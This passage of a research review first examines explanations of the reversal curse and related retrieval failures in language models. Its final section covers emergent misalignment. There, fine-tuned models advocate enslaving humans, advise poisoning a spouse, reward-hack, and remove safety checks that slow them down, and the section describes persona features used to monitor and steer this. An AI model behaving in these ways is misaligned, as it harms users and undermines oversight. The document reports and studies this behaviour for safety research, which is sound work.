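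Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same failure independently. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and every biography began with the person's name. They then trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The models almost never produced even the first name when given a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of these details before the name.

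Allen-Zhu and Li's paper circulated inside Meta on 18 September 2023 and appeared publicly on 25 September, a few days after Berglund's. It came too late to count as a warning, but it is valuable confirmation because they controlled all of the training text and could rule out a quirk of fine-tuning as the cause. They concluded that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and attributed this to training that always runs from left to right.

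### Why the reverse weights don't change

Berglund and colleagues only sketched an explanation: when a model trains on "A is B", the update improves its prediction of B from A, without accounting for whether it will later have to predict A from B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024).

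Their simplest model reads one word and predicts the next. In the easiest case to follow, it has a separate weight $\Theta_{xy}$ for every pair of words, and a higher weight makes $y$ more likely to follow $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{xy}}}{\sum_v e^{\Theta_{xv}}}$$

Training on "$x$ $y$" changes the weights by

$$\Delta\Theta_{xv} = \eta\,(1_{v=y} - p(v \mid x))$$

This same rule pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in a common direction. As before, $\eta$ is the step size, and $1_{v=y}$ equals 1 only for the correct next word. Here the rule changes only the weights that lead from $x$.

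Suppose the model knows four words: the authors Ann and Bob, and the books *Tides* and *Smoke*. Its training text gives one fact in both directions, "Ann Tides" and "Tides Ann", and the other in only one, "Bob Smoke". All the weights start at 0, so every word has a 25 per cent chance of coming next. After one pass through the text with a step size of 1, the weights are:

| Word just read | To Ann | To *Tides* | To Bob | To *Smoke* |
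|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| *Tides* | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| *Smoke* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "Bob", the model now gives *Smoke* a probability of 48 per cent, rising to about 99 per cent after 100 passes. But the model is never trained to predict what follows *Smoke*, so the last row stays at 0 and the probability of "Bob" after *Smoke* stays at 25 per cent. Learning the other fact in both directions doesn't help, because it changes only the rows for Ann and *Tides*.

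A real model shares weights between words, so learning about one word can affect another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for words represented by random high-dimensional vectors, which are almost at right angles to one another and so interfere very little. Under simplifying assumptions, they also proved it for a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture most language models use. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never rises above chance in the reverse direction.

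They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned everything in the training text but did no better than guessing on the missing directions, and the weights for those directions stayed close to zero. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses a different mathematical analysis to explain the curse in a one-layer transformer, and proves that a certain addition to the training data can help overcome it.

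If this explanation is right, a model should do better when its training requires it to predict in both directions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. These results are some evidence for the theory, but it did not predict them, because both came before the derivation.

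### Word order or the meaning of "father"

The curse could also have a less mechanical cause. A model that learns "Adam is the father of Ben" might fail on reversed questions because it doesn't understand how "father" relates to "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found a way to separate this from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families and compared questions like these:

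| Question after training on "Adam is the father of Ben" | Must the model connect "father" with "son"? | Order of the names | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Adam? | Yes | Same as in training | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of Ben? | No | Reversed | About 50% |

The models did well on the question that requires understanding the relation but badly on the one that only reverses the order. They had the same trouble with symmetric relations such as "friend", which use the same word in both directions. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. A diffusion model, a type of language model that doesn't write from left to right, showed no gap.

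This is good evidence that the models understood the relation and still failed because of the order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to models producing text from left to right. However, training on both orders closed the gap in models that still wrote from left to right, so the cause seems to be what the models learned, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues argued. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) also focuses on learned facts, and attributes the failure to a bias in how models recall them.

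The experiment used template sentences and only a few types of relation. The researchers tested one model pretrained on ordinary text, GPT-2, but only on whether it could work out relations stated in the prompt. GPT-2's reversal failures might have a different mix of causes.

### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, disagree that left-to-right training makes the curse inevitable. They link it to the binding problem, the long-standing question of how brains and artificial networks combine scattered information into unified concepts. They conjecture that a model has separate representations of Tom Smith, one in its lower layers for when it reads his name and another in its upper layers for when it predicts his name, so what it learns about one doesn't reach the other. Grosse and colleagues suggested a very similar mechanism in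 2023.

Their other conjecture is that learning about one person disturbs what the model knows about people with similar names. Let $a$ and $b$ be a network's representations of two people, built from the activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the directions in which changing each representation would increase the model's error, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the first representation by

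$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2 g_a - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\, g_b$$

The first term is the intended correction. The second comes from the other person, and is zero only if the two sets of activations don't overlap or nothing about that person needs correcting. Tom Smith and Tom Stone share a first name, so their activations probably overlap, and training on one then changes the model's representation of the other. This interference can build up from layer to layer.

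Wang and Sun tested whether names are part of the problem by replacing them with a unique symbol for each person or thing. They trained standard transformers on facts about thousands of them in both directions. For others, they trained the models on the facts in only one direction and tested the reverse. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 would mean that it always ranks second. Even models with one layer did well.

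The curse appears when a model has to work from names. Wang and Sun partly overcame it by having the model predict representations of concepts, using a design LeCun proposed, but they had to know where in the network those representations were. Performance fell steadily as more people shared each part of a name, which is consistent with the interference account.

If the result with symbols holds up, a transformer can learn a general rule for reversing facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's "period" was premature. The model of Ann and Bob can't learn such a rule because its rows are independent. Grosse and colleagues had allowed for this possibility when they warned that influence functions might miss some kinds of learning. The 24-layer transformer that failed had also used one symbol per entity, but it had only 140 reversible pairs to learn from.

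More examples may not be enough, though. In a 2026 experiment on a similar artificial task, a standard model trained on 19,800 facts in both directions still scored close to zero when tested on the reversals of other facts. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best test score from any saved version of each model, which may have inflated their results. Nobody has yet explained why the two experiments' results differ.

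### What a successful fix changes inside the model

In that experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what happens inside a model when training removes the curse. They compared ordinary next-word training with two alternatives. Blank-filling hides some words in a sentence, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Masked fine-tuning shows an ordinary left-to-right model a sentence with gaps, then trains it to write out the complete sentence.

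Next-word training almost always failed on the reversed questions. The alternatives did much better, unless the researchers never hid the source, which is the A in "A is B":

| Test | Blank-filling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models still practised filling in other words, including B, but they never had to work out A from B and never learned to. The theory of training dynamics implies this result and predates the experiment by two years, so the result supports the theory better than the earlier fixes do. The theory explains another finding less well. On the artificial symbols, blank-filling worked reliably only when training sometimes hid the source, A, and sometimes the target, B, so having to predict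 the source was necessary but not always enough.

The celebrity result also counts against Allen-Zhu and Li's prediction that a blank-filling model like BERT could not solve the problem. They reasoned that such models struggle to retrieve facts even in the original order. The 86.4 per cent came from a version of BERT, although it worked with much shorter texts than the biographies Allen-Zhu and Li used.

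Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the successful models stored "A is B" and "B is A" as one fact. If so, the activations that produce the answer should be more alike for a fact and its reverse than for two unrelated facts. But the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart in both types of model.

The researchers tested whether the two directions were still linked by a regular step, much as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen" in some models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In models trained with masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish that step from the step between two unrelated facts. In models trained with blank-filling, it confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate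 entries. Because the classifier could detect only linear patterns, a more complicated link remains possible.

A model that passes a reversal test after this training may therefore have learned a second way to retrieve the fact without recognising that both ways concern the same fact. The models do generalise to some extent, because they never saw the tested facts in reverse and had to apply what they had learned from filling gaps. But a high score doesn't show that a model has a unified understanding of the facts it has learned, and a low score isn't good evidence that it lacks one, because the models that couldn't name Ben's father had still learned that a father has a son.

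## Whether explanations of the reversal curse anticipated other retrieval failures

Most explanations of the reversal curse came after its discovery, so a harder test is whether they also led researchers to failures nobody had yet observed. Several theories from 2024 and 2025 include claims about other retrieval failures, in which a model has learned a fact but can't produce it when asked, and the dates show which claims came before the evidence.

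Experimenters found one such failure without using any of these theories. In September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li reported that models trained on their invented biographies could fail even when a question gave the person's name and asked for a detail, the same order as in the text. The models had memorised the biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when asked about people who had not appeared in their practice questions, they were almost always wrong. Training on more varied versions of the biographies helped.

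### The factorization account

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a more general problem. There are two ways to split the probability that a text contains $x_1$ followed by $x_2$:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Each split is called a factorization. Suppose $x_1$ is the author Bob and $x_2$ is his book *Smoke*. Left-to-right training fits the first factorization, so the model learns how likely *Smoke* is after "Bob". With the true probabilities, both factorizations give the same result, but with a network's estimates they can differ. The model can estimate $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ accurately and $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ badly. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten tokens, and ordinary training uses one of them. A model has the factorization curse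 if the probability it gives a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens.

In principle, the missing answer can still be calculated from what the model knows:

$$p(x_1 \mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)}{\sum_v p(v)\,p(x_2 \mid v)}$$

With four words, someone could measure the probability the model gives *Smoke* after each one. But *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) points out that real text has far too many candidates $v$ to check.

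Kitouni and colleagues draw several conclusions from their account:

- Training on text with its tokens in reverse order should not help. It turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", so the model still gets no practice at producing the name properly from what follows it.
- Blank-filling should not help much either if training always hides the same share of the tokens. If the share is small, a long name will usually be partly visible. The model also gets no practice at writing when most of the text is missing.
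- A model should struggle to find names from attributes. If it has memorised a list of footballers, each followed by a nationality and a position, it may invent an answer when someone asks which players come from a certain country.

Their proposed remedy is to vary the hidden share at random between none and all of the text, so that the model practises predicting any part from any other. They first tested the methods on artificial pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long:

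| Training method | Finds the value from the key | Finds the key from the value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right | 100% | 0% |
| Left-to-right, plus token-by-token reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

In the next test, models trained on biographies of 10,000 invented people had to give the full name that went with a birth date. Models trained with either left-to-right method scored 0 per cent, while those trained with a random share of the text hidden scored 68 per cent.

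These results match the account, but few of them were new. The biography test reproduced a failure that Allen-Zhu and Li had already published, and Golovneva and colleagues had already kept names intact when they reversed text. The claim about fixed shares was riskier, and the evidence for it is mixed, since *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* had reduced the curse in 2023 with a fixed share. Kitouni and colleagues also made and tested all their predictions in a single paper, so readers can't tell which results they expected beforehand.

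The remedy helped much less with real text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it raised small models' accuracy on reverse questions from 4.3 to 7.9 per cent, while their accuracy on forward questions fell from 14 to 11 per cent.

Of the problems the factorization account was applied to, a route-planning puzzle was the furthest from the reversal curse. Several paths lead away from one point, and the model has to write out the path that reaches a given destination. During training, it sees the correct route so far, so every step after the first is easy to predict from the one before. It therefore never learns to look ahead, and has to guess the first step. Models scored 50 per cent with ordinary training, which is what guessing would achieve, 49 per cent when trained with token reversal, and 100 per cent when trained with a random share of the tokens hidden. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh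 Nagarajan had already discovered the failure, so the factorization account did not reveal it, but it did suggest a remedy for a problem that doesn't look like the reversal curse.

### Joining two facts

A model may also learn two facts separately and fail to combine them. The mathematics of the reversal curse implies this failure too, at least in the simplest model. Suppose the model's vocabulary has four words: Ann, Bob, *Smoke* and Dublin. Its training text contains "Bob Smoke", because Bob wrote the book *Smoke*, and "Smoke Dublin", because the book is set in Dublin. Someone then asks which city Bob wrote about.

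As before, all the weights start at 0 and the step size is 1. After one pass, the weights from Bob to *Smoke* and from *Smoke* to Dublin are both 0.75. But the weight from Bob to Dublin is −0.25, because learning that *Smoke* follows Bob makes every other word less likely. The probability of Dublin after Bob falls from 25 per cent to about 17 per cent, and more training lowers it further.

In May 2024, Zhu, Huang and colleagues extended their analysis of a one-layer transformer to pairs of chained facts. The model learns both facts almost perfectly, but its probability for the combined answer ends up no better than chance. They call this intransitivity and note that earlier researchers had already observed it. Their proof doesn't settle whether larger models fail in the same way. To give the combined answer in one go, a model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up the other,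 and a deeper network has room for both steps.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested four such networks, including GPT-4o. The researchers taught the models facts about invented people and places, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that required both, such as where Russ's spouse was born, to teach the models how to join facts. The researchers then asked questions of this kind about another 243 pairs. The models usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but all four scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

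The researchers tried to repair this by forcing the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but it made no real difference. If storage order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions without the repair, because their facts would have been in the right order by chance, and the rest with it.

Models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues had said might be possible, citing earlier work. But Balesni and colleagues also taught a model only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on what it already knew about that language. The model answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly without writing out any steps. This surprised Balesni and colleagues and went against the simple theory. The model had still learned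 the two facts separately, so anyone who extended the one-layer proof to large models would have expected it to fail.

### A hypothesis that another researcher tested

Balesni and colleagues suggested that models fail to combine the two facts for much the same reason that Grosse and colleagues had given for failures when word order is reversed. A model that learns that Russ is married to Hay represents Hay as a word to produce, and that representation may not work when the model has to look up Hay's birthplace.

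Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested nearly the same idea directly. Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who was the head of state of her country. The models often named the head of state of her old country or answered "Japan". Shi then took a model's activations from reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted them into its middle layers at the words that refer to her country. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting the old country or something unrelated gave at most 20 per cent. The model could evidently get from the country to its head of state once it had the country in a usable form.

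Shi also changed the training so that the model stored new facts in this form. Accuracy on questions of this type then reached 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model scored 54 per cent on similar questions about facts it already knew. The result helps explain why another of Balesni's attempted repairs, which pushed the activations towards the word the model should produce, had failed.

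The hypothesis came before this test, and the test could have refuted it. However, Shi used only countries and other things that the models already knew, so the case where both facts are new remains open. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also attributes the failure to a different part of the network. In its experiments, the lower layers built the intermediate representation correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn it into an output instead of using it for further reasoning.

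One remedy for this newer failure later helped researchers understand and address the reversal curse. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got models to combine facts in artificial tasks by adding training examples that map each linking item to itself, such as "Smoke Smoke". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* used the same idea the following year.

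### Predicting a failure from the order of the training data

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes that a model learns to use new facts by reading consequences of facts it already knows. If it knows that John lives in Tokyo and then reads that people in John's city speak Japanese, it can predict "Japanese" by looking up his city. If it reads the consequence before the fact, it has nothing to look up and can only memorise the sentence.

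This implies that the order of the training data should matter, even when the sentences are the same. To test this, Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained some models on all the "dax" facts before the "wug" consequences, some on the consequences first, and some on both mixed together. All the models learned the training sentences. The researchers then trained them on "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the "wug" consequences. As predicted, models trained on the consequences first did much worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with models from four families.

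They also predicted that they could move the skill from one model to another by arithmetic on the weights:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,I} - W_F)$$

$W_F$ is a model's weights after it learns the facts, and $W_{F,I}$ is its weights after it then learns their consequences. The difference, $W_{F,I} - W_F$, should contain the skill of working out consequences. $W_{F'}$ is the weights of a second copy trained on the same people but with different cities. If the hypothesis is right, adding the difference to $W_{F'}$ should let the second copy work out animals from its own cities.

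The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with the most likely answer ranked 0. The graft improved the average rank of the correct animal from 9.13 to 1.13. A control graft, from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts, improved it only to 8.38.

A third experiment used measurements of the model's internals to predict which facts would be usable. They suggested that the first fact in a chain had to be stored in the early or middle layers, and the second in the late layers. When the researchers kept the first 24 layers fixed during fine-tuning, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly but could hardly use them as first links. Keeping the last eight layers fixed spoiled their use as second links instead.

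These are unusually specific predictions, and the first describes a failure that a developer would have had little reason to suspect. But the researchers created the conditions for that failure. Models generalised well when their training mixed facts and consequences, as ordinary shuffled data does. Models trained on the consequences first also generalised slightly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to another, unknown mechanism. They cite the reversal curse as a case where models fail to use what they have learned, but do not derive it from their theory.

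### A wider class of failures

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, offer the broadest account. The term comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly fail to learn this way.

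They claim that training a model on an experience with one task will not generally teach it to use that experience for a different task later, even if it has learned the later task on other examples and would answer correctly with the experience in its prompt. For example, a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may not be able to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" The claim covers the reversal curse, the failure to combine facts, and the difficulty models have in using a fact learned in one language to answer a question in another.

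Researchers already knew about all three. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly reinterpreting earlier results. Their new evidence is that artificial agents trained to find objects in mazes have trouble navigating to an object they had only passed on the way to something else. Of the failures they place in the class, this one seems most likely to have been found because of the theory. It also closely resembles the rat experiment that suggested the theory.

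Their remedy is a memory from which the system can retrieve whole past experiences. It improved performance on many of the tasks, but they tested an idealised version that always retrieved the relevant experience.

The claim is hard to refute because it is so broad. It applies when the later task is "sufficiently different" from the original one, but nobody has said how to measure that difference in advance. If a model succeeds, a defender can reply that the tasks were too similar. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several experiments in which models used facts from separate training documents, though usually not very reliably.

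*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines which kinds of known facts will support further inferences, a narrower question that is easier to test. It reports that the more easily a simple linear method can read a fact from a model's activations before fine-tuning, the more likely the fact is to support such inferences afterwards. This measure predicted the outcome better than whether the model could recall the fact. A developer could in principle use it before fine-tuning to estimate where a model will fail to generalise, but this would only identify further cases of a known problem.

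### When repeated text gets round the curse

Some models can retrieve earlier text from later text without special training. Nwadike and colleagues explain this with the US national anthem, which repeats the phrase "star-spangled banner" several times. A model that starts from a late line can continue to the next occurrence of the phrase, then produce the text that followed an earlier occurrence.

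They tested this with a two-layer transformer trained on short sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the model had to produce 79 and then 155, which comes before 264 in the sequence. It was 100 per cent accurate in every version of the test except one, in which other training sequences contained 264 and 79 followed by a different number. The model then produced that number instead. If $n$ continuations are equally common after the repeated item, the model is right about one time in $n$.

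This doesn't contradict the theories of why training leaves the reverse direction unlearned, because both steps, from 264 to 79 and from 79 to 155, run forwards. But it makes the theories less useful for forecasting. Knowing that a fact appeared in one order isn't enough to predict that a model will fail to retrieve it in the other, because repeated text may let the model reach it through forward steps. Forecasters would also need to know whether the fact appears elsewhere in the opposite order. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that such reversed text is why Mistral 7B could answer about 5 per cent of their reverse questions on Wikipedia before they fine-tuned it.

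### Which claims came first

The table divides claims into three groups: those about failures researchers already knew about, those tested in the paper that made them, and those other researchers tested later.

| Claim | Source | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can't find a name from a birth date | Kitouni and colleagues, June 2024 | 0% with ordinary training | Fitted afterwards; known since September 2023 |
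| Models can't join facts learned separately | Zhu, Huang and colleagues, May 2024 | Chance level with two new facts, about 20% with one | Fitted afterwards, though the larger tests came later |
| Reversal, chained facts and transfer between languages fail for one reason | Lampinen and colleagues, September 2025 | Retrieval helps on many tasks | Fitted afterwards |
| Token-by-token reversal won't help | Kitouni and colleagues, June 2024 | 0% on reverse questions | Same paper |
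| Hiding a fixed share won't help | Kitouni and colleagues, June 2024 | 22%, but others had some success | Same paper |
| Seeing consequences before facts prevents later use of new facts | Feng and colleagues, December 2024 | Much worse, but some ability remained | Same paper |
| A change in weights can transfer the skill of using facts | Feng and colleagues, December 2024 | Average rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13 | Same paper |
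| Agents can't easily find objects they passed while seeking others | Lampinen and colleagues, September 2025 | Supported in artificial mazes | Same paper |
| Facts taught in one document may be joined | Zhu, Huang and colleagues, May 2024 | Above chance | Tested later by Balesni and colleagues |
| New facts are stored in a form the next step can't use | Balesni and colleagues, first version 2024 | Correcting the form about doubled accuracy | Tested in 2026 by Shi |

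Nobody appears to have used an explanation of the reversal curse to predict a new kind of retrieval failure in a released language model before someone else came across it. The two claims that other researchers later tested both concern a known failure. They improved the understanding of that failure, and the second led to a better way of teaching models new facts. The best candidates for new kinds of failure are the effect of training order and the agents' trouble in mazes, but in both cases researchers found the failure in an artificial setting they had built, where their theory predicted it.

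## Emergent misalignment and the features found to drive it

Emergent misalignment is a clearer test than the reversal curse of whether explanations help prediction. Its discoverers asked other researchers how surprising the result was before publishing it. Four months later, OpenAI published an explanation based on the model's internals, and researchers have since had more than a year to work out its implications.

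### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying how well language models can describe their own habits. They trained models on examples of people choosing gambles over safe bets, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The models then called their own decisions "bold", although the examples never used words like "risk".

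Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the model for ratings out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. It refused to provide a napalm recipe, but it gave malicious answers to some harmless questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of their husband to poison him.

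In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley writes that the team was very lucky to find the effect. He doesn't know why he asked about alignment, since the experiment was about code. The question that exposed the problem gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time in its final wording, and he had asked it far fewer than 100 times. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is so weak that he thinks the team would probably have missed it.

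Betley's team published the result in February 2025. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team chose the eight questions because they had already produced interesting behaviour. The team had fixed the 48 in advance, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

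According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause it, and what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter.

Before publishing, Betley's team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The team wrote that overall, "researchers found our results highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment*, 2025). Few surprises are recorded this way, and without the record, people who learned about the effect later could easily have convinced themselves that they would have predicted it.

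### Comparing the model before and after

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reported that wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as insecure code. They then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from the model's original training, guessing that the important concepts had formed before fine-tuning. They gave the model 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the change in each feature's average activity:

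$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d_i$ to the model's activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. The researchers selected the ten features that most changed the rate of misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less.

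The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because this reduces the training error. The model also takes on those characters' other habits.

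An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of playing a careful assistant over a malicious one. The careful assistant would write a particular kind of insecure code 5 per cent of the time, and the malicious one 80 per cent. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16, so after $n$ examples they are

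$$\frac{16^n}{10{,}000}$$

After four examples, the malicious character is ahead by about 6.6 to 1. If the user had asked for flawed code for a lesson, a careful assistant would have written it too, and the odds would hardly have moved. This fits the result with educational code. (Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds, so the comparison is loose.)

The same calculation reveals a gap in the explanation. A kind programmer who knew nothing about security would also write insecure code 80 per cent of the time, so every example would favour that persona just as much. Someone who accepted the persona theory before the experiment could reasonably have predicted a friendly but incompetent assistant. The researchers in Betley's survey might have found the praise for Hitler surprising even if they had known the theory.

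### What steering shows about the cause

Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers by strengthening its toxic persona feature. Weakening the feature in fine-tuned models reduced such answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

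Testing the feature both up and down is important because its increase after fine-tuning could have been a by-product of the misbehaviour, and turning it up in a normal model shows only that it can cause misbehaviour. Turning it down in the fine-tuned model shows that the misbehaviour there depends at least partly on activity in the feature's direction.

However, the researchers had searched 1,000 features for the ones that steered best, so many others might have done nearly as well. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using open models, whose weights anyone can download. From the features that had increased most during fine-tuning, they selected some whose labels suggested a link with misbehaviour, and compared them with 50 random features per model. In the three models for which they give averages, the random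 features produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time, while the selected ones averaged between 2 and 5 per cent.

The most powerful feature was in Gemma 3 27B and responded to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Turning it up made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning the model on bad advice. The same kind of feature had therefore been found in another company's model. But only a fifth of the selected features had this effect, and how much a feature had increased during fine-tuning did not indicate whether it would cause misalignment.

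The emergence of a bad character seems to be only part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning some of them back up restores good behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found the same in Llama. Turning up a feature connected with the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent in a model trained on bad medical advice.

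### What the explanation foresaw

OpenAI hoped the explanation would help developers anticipate how a dataset would change a model. It suggested they ask "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave in other situations.

Wang and colleagues' best evidence that misalignment can be predicted comes from models they trained on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, or 75 per cent of the code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent. They propose using it as an early warning, but they measured it in separate models trained on different mixtures, not in one model as it got worse. A developer who responded to the feature at 5 per cent would have been responding to a model that still passed the test. The researchers had also chosen the feature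 because they already knew what kind of failure to look for.

In a more promising result, the toxic persona feature became more active in a model whose problems the main test of misalignment missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) in programming exercises. The model scored 0 per cent on the main test, but further tests showed that it had become more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that slowed it down.

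But the persona explanation didn't lead them to this experiment. They present it as a "natural question raised by the emergent misalignment phenomenon", and they cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which rewarding obvious cheating led models to cheat in subtler ways. They also acknowledge that finding a misbehaviour nobody has identified would be harder than what they did.

Other researchers went on to find more kinds of training data that change a model's behaviour broadly:

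- In June 2025, the same month as OpenAI's explanation, a group at Imperial College London reported the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Quanta Magazine gives a rate of 40 per cent. This result was too early to have come from the persona account.
- In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broad misalignment from reward hacking in the kind of training that developers use for real products. Wang and colleagues' experiment had already made reward hacking an obvious thing to investigate, whether or not personas were the cause.
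- In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes one of its results, in which training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed the identity a model seemed to adopt.

The bird names are the best candidate for a new kind of failure that the persona account could have revealed. They aren't malicious, so anyone looking for harmful data would have ignored them, but OpenAI's question about what sort of person would give such answers points to someone from the past. Two of the authors, Andy Arditi and Owain Evans, had worked on persona directions earlier in 2025, so the team knew the idea. That doesn't show they used it to predict the result, since the order of publication is equally consistent with the team deriving the experiment from the persona account and with applying the account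 afterwards.

### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If every misaligned model changed in the same way, developers could watch for that change whatever data they used. Also in June 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported evidence that this might be so. They used a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder, subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones:

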